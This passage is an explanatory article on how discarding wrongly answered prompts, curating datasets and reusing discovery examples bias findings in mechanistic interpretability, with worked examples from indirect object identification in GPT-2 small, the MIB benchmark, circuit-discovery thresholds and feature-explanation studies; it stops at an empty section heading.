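# Selection bias from analysing only correct answers in interpretability research, and what separate validation sets do about it

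## How examples enter a study of a model's mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies a neural network's mechanism, meaning the internal computation that turns an input into an output. Researchers record the numbers that a trained model's parts produce between the input and the answer, and try to work out what each part contributes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast this approach with behavioural evaluation, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

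A language model accepts any text, so a researcher studying its mechanisms has to choose some prompts (input texts), run the model on them and generalise from the results. Many researchers then discard the prompts that the model answered wrongly, because they want to explain how the model does the task. If the discarded prompts differ from the rest in ways that matter, the conclusion suffers from selection bias, because it fits the remaining prompts but not the wider set that the researcher meant to describe. Checking results on a separate validation set, a standard precaution in machine learning, addresses a different error. It helps with selection bias only if the validation set still includes prompts that the model answered wrongly.

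### The indirect object task

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, gives the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The sensible next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the last clause, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI.

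Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and studied it in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. For each sentence, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here Mary's minus John's, so it is positive when the model gives Mary the higher probability. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56 and was positive for 99.3% of them. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The measure ignores every other token in the vocabulary, and the right name's probability averaged only 49%.

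GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It has 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. Attention heads mainly carry information from one position in the text to another, such as from an earlier name to the end of the sentence. MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. Every head and MLP layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. This additive structure lets a researcher change one part while the rest of the model runs as before. A component is any part that a researcher can study on its own in this way, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a connection between two of them.

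### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means replacing a component's activity with an uninformative value to see what changes. If ablating one head cuts the logit difference from 3.5 to 1, the model was relying on that head. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three replacement values in use: zero, the component's average activity over a dataset, and its activity on another input. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on a component's average output as a baseline. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Peter and Anna went to the store, Tom gave an apple to". These sentences keep the grammar of the originals but lack the repeated name, which is the clue to the answer.

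In activation patching, the researcher replaces a component's activity with the value it takes on another input. For the running example, the other input could be a sentence that ends "Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is John. The researcher runs the model on both sentences, copies one head's activity from the second run into the first, and measures the logit difference. A shift towards John means that the head was carrying information about who gave the apple. Some papers also use the term for replacing activity with zeros or averages.

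### Circuits and circuit faithfulness

A circuit is a small set of components that a researcher proposes as the mechanism for one task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit containing 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Duplicate token heads detect that a name has occurred twice, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) turn later attention away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also has a few supporting groups, including backup heads that take over when the name movers fail. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running, so their circuit covers only the attention heads.

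To test a circuit, a researcher ablates the rest of the model and asks how closely what remains reproduces the full model's behaviour. This is circuit faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues define it as a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(N) − m(empty))

In this formula, m measures task performance, usually as the average logit difference. N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. If, to use invented numbers, the average logit difference is 3.0 for the full model, 2.5 for the circuit and 0.5 for the empty model, then f = (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8. The circuit therefore recovers 80% of the full model's gain over the empty model. f would be 0 if the circuit recovered none of that gain and 1 if it matched the full model on average.

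The ratio can also exceed 1. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, apply the same formula to the indirect object task and report a value of 1.49 for circuits from one automated method. Those circuits favour the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does, so they are worse descriptions of the model even though they do the task better.

Not every paper uses this formula. Wang and colleagues took the difference between model and circuit, which was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, and therefore credited their circuit with 87% of the model's performance. Applied to the invented numbers, their method gives 2.5 / 3.0, or 83%, whereas the ratio gave 80%. Percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

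Whichever version a researcher uses, m is an average over examples. A circuit that averages 2.5 may score close to 2.5 on every sentence, or it may match the model on most sentences and fail badly on a few. If the researcher removes those few, f rises even though the circuit hasn't changed. The selection gap is the amount by which a measure such as f changes when a study keeps only the correct answers.

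### Where a researcher chooses examples

A researcher chooses examples at five points in a study: when gathering prompts, dropping wrong answers, choosing components, tuning thresholds and testing the result.

In the workflow that Conmy and colleagues describe, researchers observe a behaviour, build a dataset of prompts that brings it out and choose a measure of the model's performance. They prefer a clearly defined behaviour, since a vague one would probably involve a mix of circuits that is hard to interpret. The prompts are curated and often built from templates, as in the indirect object task. A study's full sample is every example gathered for it, whether the model answers correctly or not. Barez and colleagues point out that in this line of work the dataset defines the capability under study, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. To that extent,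 changing the prompts changes what the study has to explain.

The correct-only sample leaves out the examples a model answers wrongly. Mueller and colleagues use this kind of sample in the half of their benchmark about locating where a model stores a particular concept, such as the carried 1 in an addition. They remove an example if the model gets the original prompt or any of the accompanying altered prompts wrong. The share of examples removed varies a great deal. Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, answered 65% of the benchmark's addition questions correctly, so such a rule would remove at least a third of them.

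The error rate also depends on how a wrong answer is defined. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-2 small choose between the two names in the sentence and counted 884 errors in 100,000 prompts, under 1%. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let the same model continue the sentence freely, accepted only the right name as its first word, and counted 61 errors in 300 prompts, about 20%. The two teams generated their prompts differently, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference, but a filter that removes under 1% of the data under one rule could remove a fifth under another.

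The discovery set contains the examples a researcher uses to look for the mechanism. The researcher patches or ablates each component on these examples and keeps the components with the largest effects.

Researchers have to choose how large an effect must be for a connection to count as part of a circuit. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the model's output and tests one connection at a time. It discards a connection if removing it changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold. Zhang and colleagues ran ACDC on a second task, in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. They obtained a circuit of 129 connections with a threshold of 0.005 and one of 52 with a threshold of 0.02. Researchers usually choose between such circuits by comparing how they perform on a set of examples.

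The last choice is which examples to test on. A test set, in the strict sense, is one that the researcher uses once, after fixing every other choice. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), a study of when models ask for assistance, reports patching experiments on 512 fresh questions, with the layers and positions to patch chosen beforehand on 128 questions from a different collection.

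### A changed population and a reused sample

These choices can go wrong in two ways. The first is that a filtered sample describes a different population. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 300 prompts involved eight objects, including "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody gave "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Keys sentences therefore make up 15% of the full sample but only three of the 239 prompts in the correct-only sample, a little over 1%. The pattern held when Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated the prompts again with five different random seeds, with failure rates on keys sentences between 75% and 93%.

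A circuit found on those 239 prompts would be a circuit for sentences about drinks, books and flowers, and a paper that presented it as the way GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects would claim more than its sample supports. The counts alone do not show whether the model computes its answer differently when the object is a set of keys. If it does, a researcher would have almost no chance of noticing from three sentences in 239.

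The second problem is that reusing a sample tends to exaggerate the effect of whatever the researcher used it to select. Suppose a researcher ablates each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn and measures the drop in logit difference over 25 sentences, and that none of the heads has any real effect on the behaviour being studied. The measured drops will still scatter around zero by chance. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the largest of the 144 drops will typically be about 0.5. A researcher who picks that head and reports its effect on the same 25 sentences will report 0.5 for a head that does nothing. On 25 new sentences, the expected drop is zero. The same risk applies when a researcher picks a threshold or circuit size for its high score on some examples, because part of that score is due to luck.

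Researchers can avoid reusing examples by measuring on held-out ones, which played no part in discovery. Papers use the word "validation" in two senses, so readers have to check which one is meant. In machine learning, a validation set is usually for tuning. Mueller and colleagues provide one for adjusting methods, and Zhang and colleagues use theirs to choose circuit size, taking the smallest circuit whose faithfulness on the validation set reaches 0.85. Every circuit selected this way scores at least 0.85 on that set, so the evidence for these circuits has to come from the separate test set. In other papers, validation means checking a finding. Wang and colleagues use the word for the tests they run on their finished circuit. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study of how models handle words given new meanings, uses "held-out validation" for a procedure that picks the best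 place to patch on one set of items and evaluates that choice on the others.

A held-out test set doesn't correct selection bias if the researcher removed the wrong answers before splitting the data. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit on 120 of the 239 prompts that GPT-2 small answered correctly and tests it on the other 119. The test score is a fair estimate of how the circuit does on correctly answered prompts, but the test set contains at most three keys sentences. If the researcher instead uses all 300 prompts both to find the circuit and to test it, the keys sentences appear in their true proportion, but reusing the prompts inflates the score. A test set avoids both errors if the researcher draws it from all 300 prompts, including those the model answered wrongly, and doesn't use it until the circuit is final.

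## Gathering prompts: curated sets or random samples

A researcher can write prompts that bring out one behaviour, as Wang and colleagues did with their 15 sentence templates, or draw random text from a large corpus and study whatever the model does with it. Curation filters the data before the model answers anything, because the researcher chooses which situations to include, so a curated study can mislead even if the researcher keeps every wrong answer. Random text avoids that filter but contains few instances of most behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in one sentence out of 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 sentences has a 61% chance of missing it.

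### Why researchers curate

Conmy and colleagues illustrate the standard workflow with a study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model completes the second year with a number above 17. Hanna and colleagues measured this as the probability of endings above 17 minus the probability of the rest. They then wrote a matching set of prompts whose first year ends in 01, so that almost any ending is late enough. The two sets differ only in that year, so if swapping a component's activity between them changes the answer, the component must depend on the year. They found early components that respond to the "17" and late MLP layers that raise the logits of larger numbers.

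Random text rarely contains such pairs, and an ordinary sentence involves grammar, facts and style at once, which can mix the circuits that Conmy and colleagues want to keep separate. Researchers have explained a few small models on every kind of input they were trained on, but Conmy and colleagues considered that intractable for language models in 2023. They also describe researchers repeating the whole cycle with a slightly different dataset until they are satisfied with the explanation. That is a reasonable way to explore, but it can fit the prompts to the explanation, because researchers may drop prompts that give unclear results before anyone counts them.

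In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay Anthropic published in 2024, Olah and Jermyn give a broader defence of studying individual cases closely. They argue that interpretability is too young a field to rely mainly on summary statistics. A physicist comparing two theories of gravity can look for a measurement that would distinguish them, but interpretability researchers often don't know which explanations to compare. Similarly, a physicist of the 1800s listing possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions. A precise number may also measure the wrong property. Olah and Jermyn recall that summary statistics once made a new training technique at Anthropic look promising, until researchers inspected the results one by one and found the statistics misleading.

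These are all reasons to look closely at examples, which a researcher could also do with a random sample. Whether choosing the examples is safe is a separate question.

### The charge of cherry-picking

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that some of the field's best-known papers rest on hand-picked cases. One of his targets was feature visualisation, in which a researcher adjusts an image until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. He contrasted the cover images of a 2017 article by Olah and others, which are easy to describe, with random visualisations from OpenAI Microscope, a public collection. The random ones were noticeably less clear and, in his experience, quite typical. The comparison is informal, since the two sets came from different networks and nobody rated the images blind, but readers still have reason to ask how many neurons Olah and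 his colleagues looked at before choosing a few.

A network contains so many neurons and possible circuits that some will look meaningful by chance, just as the largest of 144 chance effects looks like a finding. Casper accepts examples as illustrations, but he objects when a paper moves from one chosen example to the next without testing systematically or correcting for the number of hypotheses tried. He makes the same complaint about the choice of tasks, because researchers seldom explain why they studied one task and not another, and they may have kept the tasks that worked. He also worries that if researchers judge methods by their best results, they will produce methods that work well in the best case and perhaps not in the average one.

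Olah and Jermyn answer this charge by arguing that some patterns are too complex and detailed to come from noise or from the instrument. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, he had found something real, even if he had also looked at hundreds of dull objects and reported none of them. This argument supports claims that a pattern exists, but not the claims Casper questions, which are about how common a pattern is or what a neuron does in general. Olah and Jermyn also warn that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work, and that striking structure can have an uninteresting source. For example, certain saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, look intricate mostly because they reproduce the structure of the image.

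Casper wants exploratory work to continue, provided that researchers label it as exploratory. He credits Wang and colleagues with good ablation tests and thinks the papers he criticises make fairly compelling cases for their hypotheses. The remaining dispute is about how much a reader should infer from examples that the author chose.

Researchers can partly address selection bias by choosing components at random. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) studied Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers drew 100 features and 100 ordinary neurons at random. A second model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activity on held-out text. On average, its predictions were significantly more accurate for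 the features than for the neurons, so the advantage did not depend on a few hand-picked examples. Researchers who choose components at random must still decide which texts to use when explaining each one.

### Narrow explanations on ordinary text

An explanation that fits curated prompts may account for little of what a component does elsewhere. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Researchers have demonstrated this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and several sceptics, discusses replacing such a head with code that does only this. The participants estimated that, on ordinary text, the code would recover perhaps 10–20% of the improvement in prediction that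 the real head provides.

Nanda was similarly cautious about a neuron that he and his colleagues had described as detecting French. They had studied it on EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and had not tried hard to show that it is active only on French text. Sceptics thought it might respond to something more specific that happens to occur in French.

They also argued that even a high score on random text is weak evidence for an explanation. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, and GPT-2 small already achieves most of the improvement from a badly damaged model to GPT-4. An explanation could therefore recover most of a model's performance and still omit everything that distinguishes a capable model from a weak one. One participant estimated that an explanation would need to recover about 99%. Nanda doubted that interpretability needs to reach that figure,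 partly because ablation disturbs a model in ways unrelated to the explanation. He also suggested that GPT-4 is better than GPT-3.5 because it gets the answer right in a few crucial places where GPT-3.5 does not. If so, prompts chosen to test those places could reveal more than a random sample, which would rarely include them.

Curated prompts can also make it impossible to tell two explanations apart. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a translation model and a dataset in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active on all of these examples might represent "doctor" or "male", and more examples of the same kind would not reveal which. The difference matters when testing whether the model infers gender from profession. The paper also cites a real case in which researchers used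 chat-formatted data to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise to web text.

### Top-activating and random examples

Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading its top-activating examples, the texts in a corpus that activate it most strongly. These texts are a highly selected sample, even though no one picks them by hand.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how badly such a sample can mislead. They studied the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. Sentences from novels suggested a third interpretation.

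To see how general the problem was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons, against 14% of the random sets. They also both found one in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. A clear theme among the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together, so that the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related sentences, which differs from corpus to corpus.

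*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared explanations that a language model wrote from a feature's top-activating examples with explanations it wrote from examples across the feature's whole range of activity. Those written from top-activating examples were concise and specific but missed many weaker activations, while those written from the whole range were too broad. A researcher who scored the explanations only on top-activating examples would not have noticed the missed activations, because the test would have left out the same weaker examples.

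Testing on a wider sample still requires a random control like that of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

### Changing the prompts in the indirect object task

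Wang and colleagues described their circuit for indirect objects as a simple algorithm that finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Their standard prompts don't include sentences in which both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, created such sentences by inserting "Mary was happy" just before the part in which John gives something away, so that Mary's name also occurs twice. In a second variant, Mary's name occurs three times. They generated 200 prompts of each kind and compared GPT-2 small with the original circuit on them.

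| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The algorithm should fail on both variants, yet the full model still made Mary about eight times as probable as John when each name occurred twice. The circuit did even better, so the ratio of its score to the full model's was well above 1. Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the ablation used to test circuits, which removes every path from the individual words to the duplicate token heads except the one from the second "John". These heads can therefore mark only John as repeated, however often Mary appears. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

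Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit on each prompt variant. Both new circuits contained all of the original attention heads. The overlap in connections was 92% for the first variant and 85% for the second, and the differences were additional connections from the extra words. Their conclusion that the circuit generalises surprisingly well is fair as to which heads the model uses, but the original circuit, tested unchanged, was not faithful on either variant. The variants also stay close to the original template, so the experiment provides little evidence about indirect objects in ordinary prose.

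### Circuits for rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) varied only how common the words in a prompt were and found, on a larger scale, that overlap and performance diverged. The study used five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Their training corpus is public, so anyone can count how often a word appears in it. In the task, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word and ten distracting words, then the first five again, and must produce the target. The task works the same way whichever words are used.

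Makou and colleagues sorted words into four frequency bands with matched word lengths, and added a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They generated three new datasets for each combination of the five models and five conditions, and ran ACDC on each dataset, which gave 75 circuits. They chose each model's pruning threshold using only the control condition, so that tuning could not create differences between the bands.

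They first measured how much each pair of circuits overlapped by dividing the number of connections the two share by the number found in either. They then ran each circuit on words from the other bands. In the table, "common" covers the two bands of more frequent words and "rare" the other two.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rare-word circuits on common words | Common-word circuits on rare words |
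|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits comes from rerunning the search on new examples, rather than from word frequency. Two circuits for words in the same frequency band share only 38% of their connections, while a circuit for rare words and one for common words share 37%. The gap between same-band and cross-band overlap is small but statistically reliable in all five models.

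To test whether the gap reflects different computations, Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one band. The average gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the band that supplied the added connections. If those connections did specialised work, they should have helped mainly on their own band. Only 1–2% of these band-specific connections appeared in every repeated search. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation and call the apparent differences "phantom specialization".

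The result also depended on which connections the researchers left active. A common, lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit, while a stricter test keeps only the connections the search selected. The lenient test raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, which hid differences that the strict test could measure.

A negative result like this is informative only to the extent that the test can detect a difference, so Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling memorised pairs. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components, and the same procedure detected the difference. In the main experiment, the procedure could have missed an advantage smaller than roughly 1 to 3 percentage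 points, and it did not examine individual token positions or features within a component. The result is also doubtful for the smallest Pythia model, which solved only 30–67% of the problems. Finally, varying frequency changes a prompt only mildly. Makou and colleagues cite other work in which different sentence templates for the indirect object task led to systematically different circuits, and averaging over templates would hide such differences.

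When two prompt sets produce different-looking circuits, the difference is weak evidence of two mechanisms until someone has run each circuit on the other set. The choice of words still matters, because the largest model's circuits for common words reached only 72% accuracy on rare ones, while the model itself answered at least 93% correctly in every frequency band. Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. The asymmetry between common-word and rare-word circuits did not appear in a second task, subject–verb agreement.

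### Case selection in Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The graphs come from a more interpretable replacement model that only approximates the original. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and Lindsey and colleagues call them existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools".

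This filter keeps prompts on which the method worked, while a correct-only filter keeps prompts the model answered correctly, and both can favour simple cases. To limit reuse of data, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels for groups of features before measuring the effect of changing those features, and tried to leave follow-up experiments until they had identified a case. Those experiments make the individual findings more credible, but cannot show how often the same mechanisms operate on the other three-quarters of prompts.

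The best-known case from Lindsey and colleagues is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line, and suppressing them changed how that line ended. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They could not tell whether the model does not always plan or whether their replacement model lacked the relevant features.

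*What's the Plan?*, published in 2026, studied the same question in many models using steering, a simpler technique that adds a chosen vector to a model's activity. Steering could change the upcoming rhyme across the models tested, so the finding extends well beyond one couplet. The details may not generalize, because in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters, steering experiments located the plan at the last word of the first line, not at the line break.

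### Discovering on curated prompts and testing on random text

Researchers can use curated prompts to show that a mechanism exists and produces a behaviour under controlled conditions. They need a sample chosen without regard to their explanation to estimate how often the mechanism operates or to find out what a component mostly does. A study can use both kinds of prompts, one after the other.

One attention head in GPT-2 small has been studied on both curated prompts and ordinary text. Wang and colleagues noticed that it lowers the logit of the correct name on their templates. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing later proposed that it performs copy suppression, lowering the probability of a token that earlier layers favour and that has already appeared in the text. As Nanda recounts in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, they tested this on the full range of text.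 Restricting the head to operations resembling copy suppression preserved 77% of its contribution to prediction, and a more specific version of the explanation preserved 30–40%. Nanda also believed that they had sampled at random from the 5% of cases where the head helped most, set aside the clear instances of copy suppression, and found mostly variants of it among the rest. His critics replied that 30–40% is not a complete explanation.

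Most text doesn't involve the task that a circuit is meant to explain, so the random sample has to come from passages where the task arises. For indirect objects, a researcher could collect every sentence in a corpus that mentions two people and then has one of them give something to the other, and sample from those at random. The sample should include sentences that the model completes wrongly.

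*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of how to gather prompts for studying features. A language model wrote a description of each feature from up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's range of activity. A second model tested the description on separate articles, using up to 50 examples from across the range and 50 random examples on which the feature was inactive. A harder version used examples on which the feature was inactive but a similar one was active. The researchers applied the procedure to the 100 features whose removal did the most damage and to 100 active features drawn at random.

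Using equal numbers of active and inactive examples makes such a test efficient, but it does not reflect ordinary text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a description correctly flags 90% of the active examples and wrongly flags 5% of the inactive ones. In a balanced test, about 95% of the flagged examples are active. If the feature is active on only 1% of tokens in ordinary text, that figure falls to about 15%, because there are so many inactive tokens that the wrongly flagged ones outnumber the correctly flagged ones. A reader therefore needs to know both the balanced test score and how often the feature is active to judge how well a description fits ordinary text.

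## Deciding whether to drop the wrong answers

After running the model on the prompts, a researcher has to decide what to do with the ones it answers wrongly. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) calls dropping them standard practice. The reasons for dropping them are sound, but most justify a narrower filter than the usual one.

### Why researchers filter

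A model that can't do a task may have no mechanism for it. GPT-2 small scores 0% on the addition questions in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), so a circuit found on those questions couldn't explain how the model adds. Mueller and colleagues, who built the benchmark, say that a mechanistic analysis is generally meaningful only if the model does well on both the task and the altered prompts used for patching.

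Low accuracy can have another cause, however. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters on a simple programming task, closing one to four open brackets at the end of a line of code. Each number of closing brackets has its own token, so the models must choose between four tokens. Every GPT-2 model scored 0% when the line needed four brackets. Rai and colleagues then checked which of the four tokens each attention head and MLP neuron favoured. In CodeLlama-7b, a model for programming, one head favoured the right token almost every time at all four lengths, while the full model averaged 96%. Less reliable components promoted wrong tokens and sometimes outweighed the reliable ones. When the researchers amplified the most reliable components, the accuracy of some models rose from 0% to around 100%.

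Keeping only correct answers would have removed every four-bracket prompt from the GPT-2 data and hidden this conflict. However, the evidence for a sound mechanism is weaker in the smallest model. A component that always promotes the four-bracket token is right on every four-bracket prompt without counting anything. Rai and colleagues guard against this by requiring at least 70% accuracy on two or more lengths. Only one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and none of its neurons met that standard.

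Some patching experiments also require the model to answer both prompts correctly. In one of MIB's tests, a researcher proposes that certain features of a layer's activity hold the carried 1 in an addition. The model is given 17 + 25, which involves a carry, and the researcher replaces those features with their values from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the proposal is right, the model should drop the carry and answer 32 instead of 42. But if the model had already answered 32 before patching because it failed to carry, it could answer 32 again even if the features had nothing to do with carrying, and this would be counted as a success. The test is also unreliable if the model gets 30 + 47 wrong by adding a carry, because the copied features may then hold a 1 where the researcher assumed a 0.

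*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), a study of models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text, drops wrong answers for a related reason. The experiment corrupts one input, copies in activity from the uncorrupted run and checks whether the right answer returns. This test only makes sense if the uncorrupted run gave the right answer.

This argument applies to tests that check for a particular right output, but a logit difference between two names can be computed for every sentence, whichever name the model prefers. Researchers can also use the model's own response as the target, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) does for tasks without a known right answer. The method records activity with the response blanked out, then copies parts of it into a run that includes the response to find the components needed to reproduce that response.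 The response doesn't have to be correct, so researchers could also apply the method to errors.

The remaining reason is noise. Punzo and colleagues calculate faithfulness separately for each pair of prompts and then take the average:

f = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Here "clean" and "corrupt" are the full model's scores on the two prompts, and "patched" is the score on the corrupt prompt after the researcher copies in the circuit's activity from the clean prompt. If the clean and corrupt scores differ by 2, an error of 0.1 in the patched score changes f by 0.05. If they differ by only 0.1, the same error changes f by 1, and a few such pairs can dominate the average. Wrong answers don't necessarily cause this problem, because a model can be wrong by a large margin. Punzo and colleagues handled small differences separately, drawing their discovery examples only from pairs whose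 scores differed by more than 0.5.

A researcher can also reduce noise by removing connections instead of examples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. One team noticed that the same connection could help on some examples of a task and hurt on others, so it resampled the training examples and discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign. The resulting circuits matched the full model especially closely. This method keeps the examples, but it could discard a connection that matters only when the model makes a mistake.

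### Two questions and two measures

A correct-only sample suits a study of how the model succeeds, but the full sample is better suited to studying how it behaves on the task, including its errors and whatever produces them. Even a researcher who cares only about success needs some failures for comparison. If a head behaves the same way on right and wrong answers, its behaviour can't explain why the model got some of them right, and a researcher can't check for this with correct answers alone.

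Mueller and colleagues draw a similar line in the half of MIB that compares methods for finding circuits. Researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the components that improve performance and finding every component with a measurable effect, good or bad. Mueller and colleagues give each aim its own measure. Both begin with the ratio f, calculated for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them. If k is the proportion of connections in the circuit C_k, the two measures are:

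CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. A circuit that favours the right answer twice as strongly as the full model has f = 2, which raises CPR but worsens CMD.

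Mueller and colleagues join the ten points with straight lines, so a method gets some credit even if its circuits recover none of the model's performance at any size up to 50%. In that case, f rises from 0 at 50% to 1 for the full model, which gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Randomly chosen connections got these scores on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small.

One method can look very different on the two measures. On the indirect object task in Gemma-2 2B, a method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients scored 3.20 on CPR and 0.04 on CMD. The scores come from different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues kept the connections with the highest positive effects, and the resulting circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as Gemma does, averaged over circuit size. For CMD, they kept the connections with the largest effects in either direction,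 and those circuits stayed close to Gemma. A component that lowers the right name's logit, such as the head in GPT-2 small, would tend to drop out of the first kind of circuit and stay in the second. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, different teams did best on the two measures.

CMD is better for explaining behaviour that includes mistakes, but a circuit with a good score doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 3 and −1, while a circuit's are 1 and 1. Both pairs average 1, so f is 1 and the circuit appears to match the model perfectly, even though the model gets the second prompt wrong and the circuit gets it right. Zhang and colleagues address this by checking whether circuits reproduce individual errors.

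The sample matters as well as the measure, because on a correct-only sample CMD would register components that push towards the wrong answer only where other components outweighed them. The other half of MIB, on locating concepts, keeps only examples that the model gets right in every version. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension, and compare it to what CMD does for circuits.

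The circuit half has a coarser rule. According to Arad and colleagues, it concentrates on model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy. This rules out tasks the model can't do, such as the harder science questions for Gemma-2 2B, which scored 59% on them, but up to a quarter of the answers in the sample can still be wrong. The filter is strict enough for a researcher whose only worry is that there may be no mechanism to find.

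### How filtering pairs compounds

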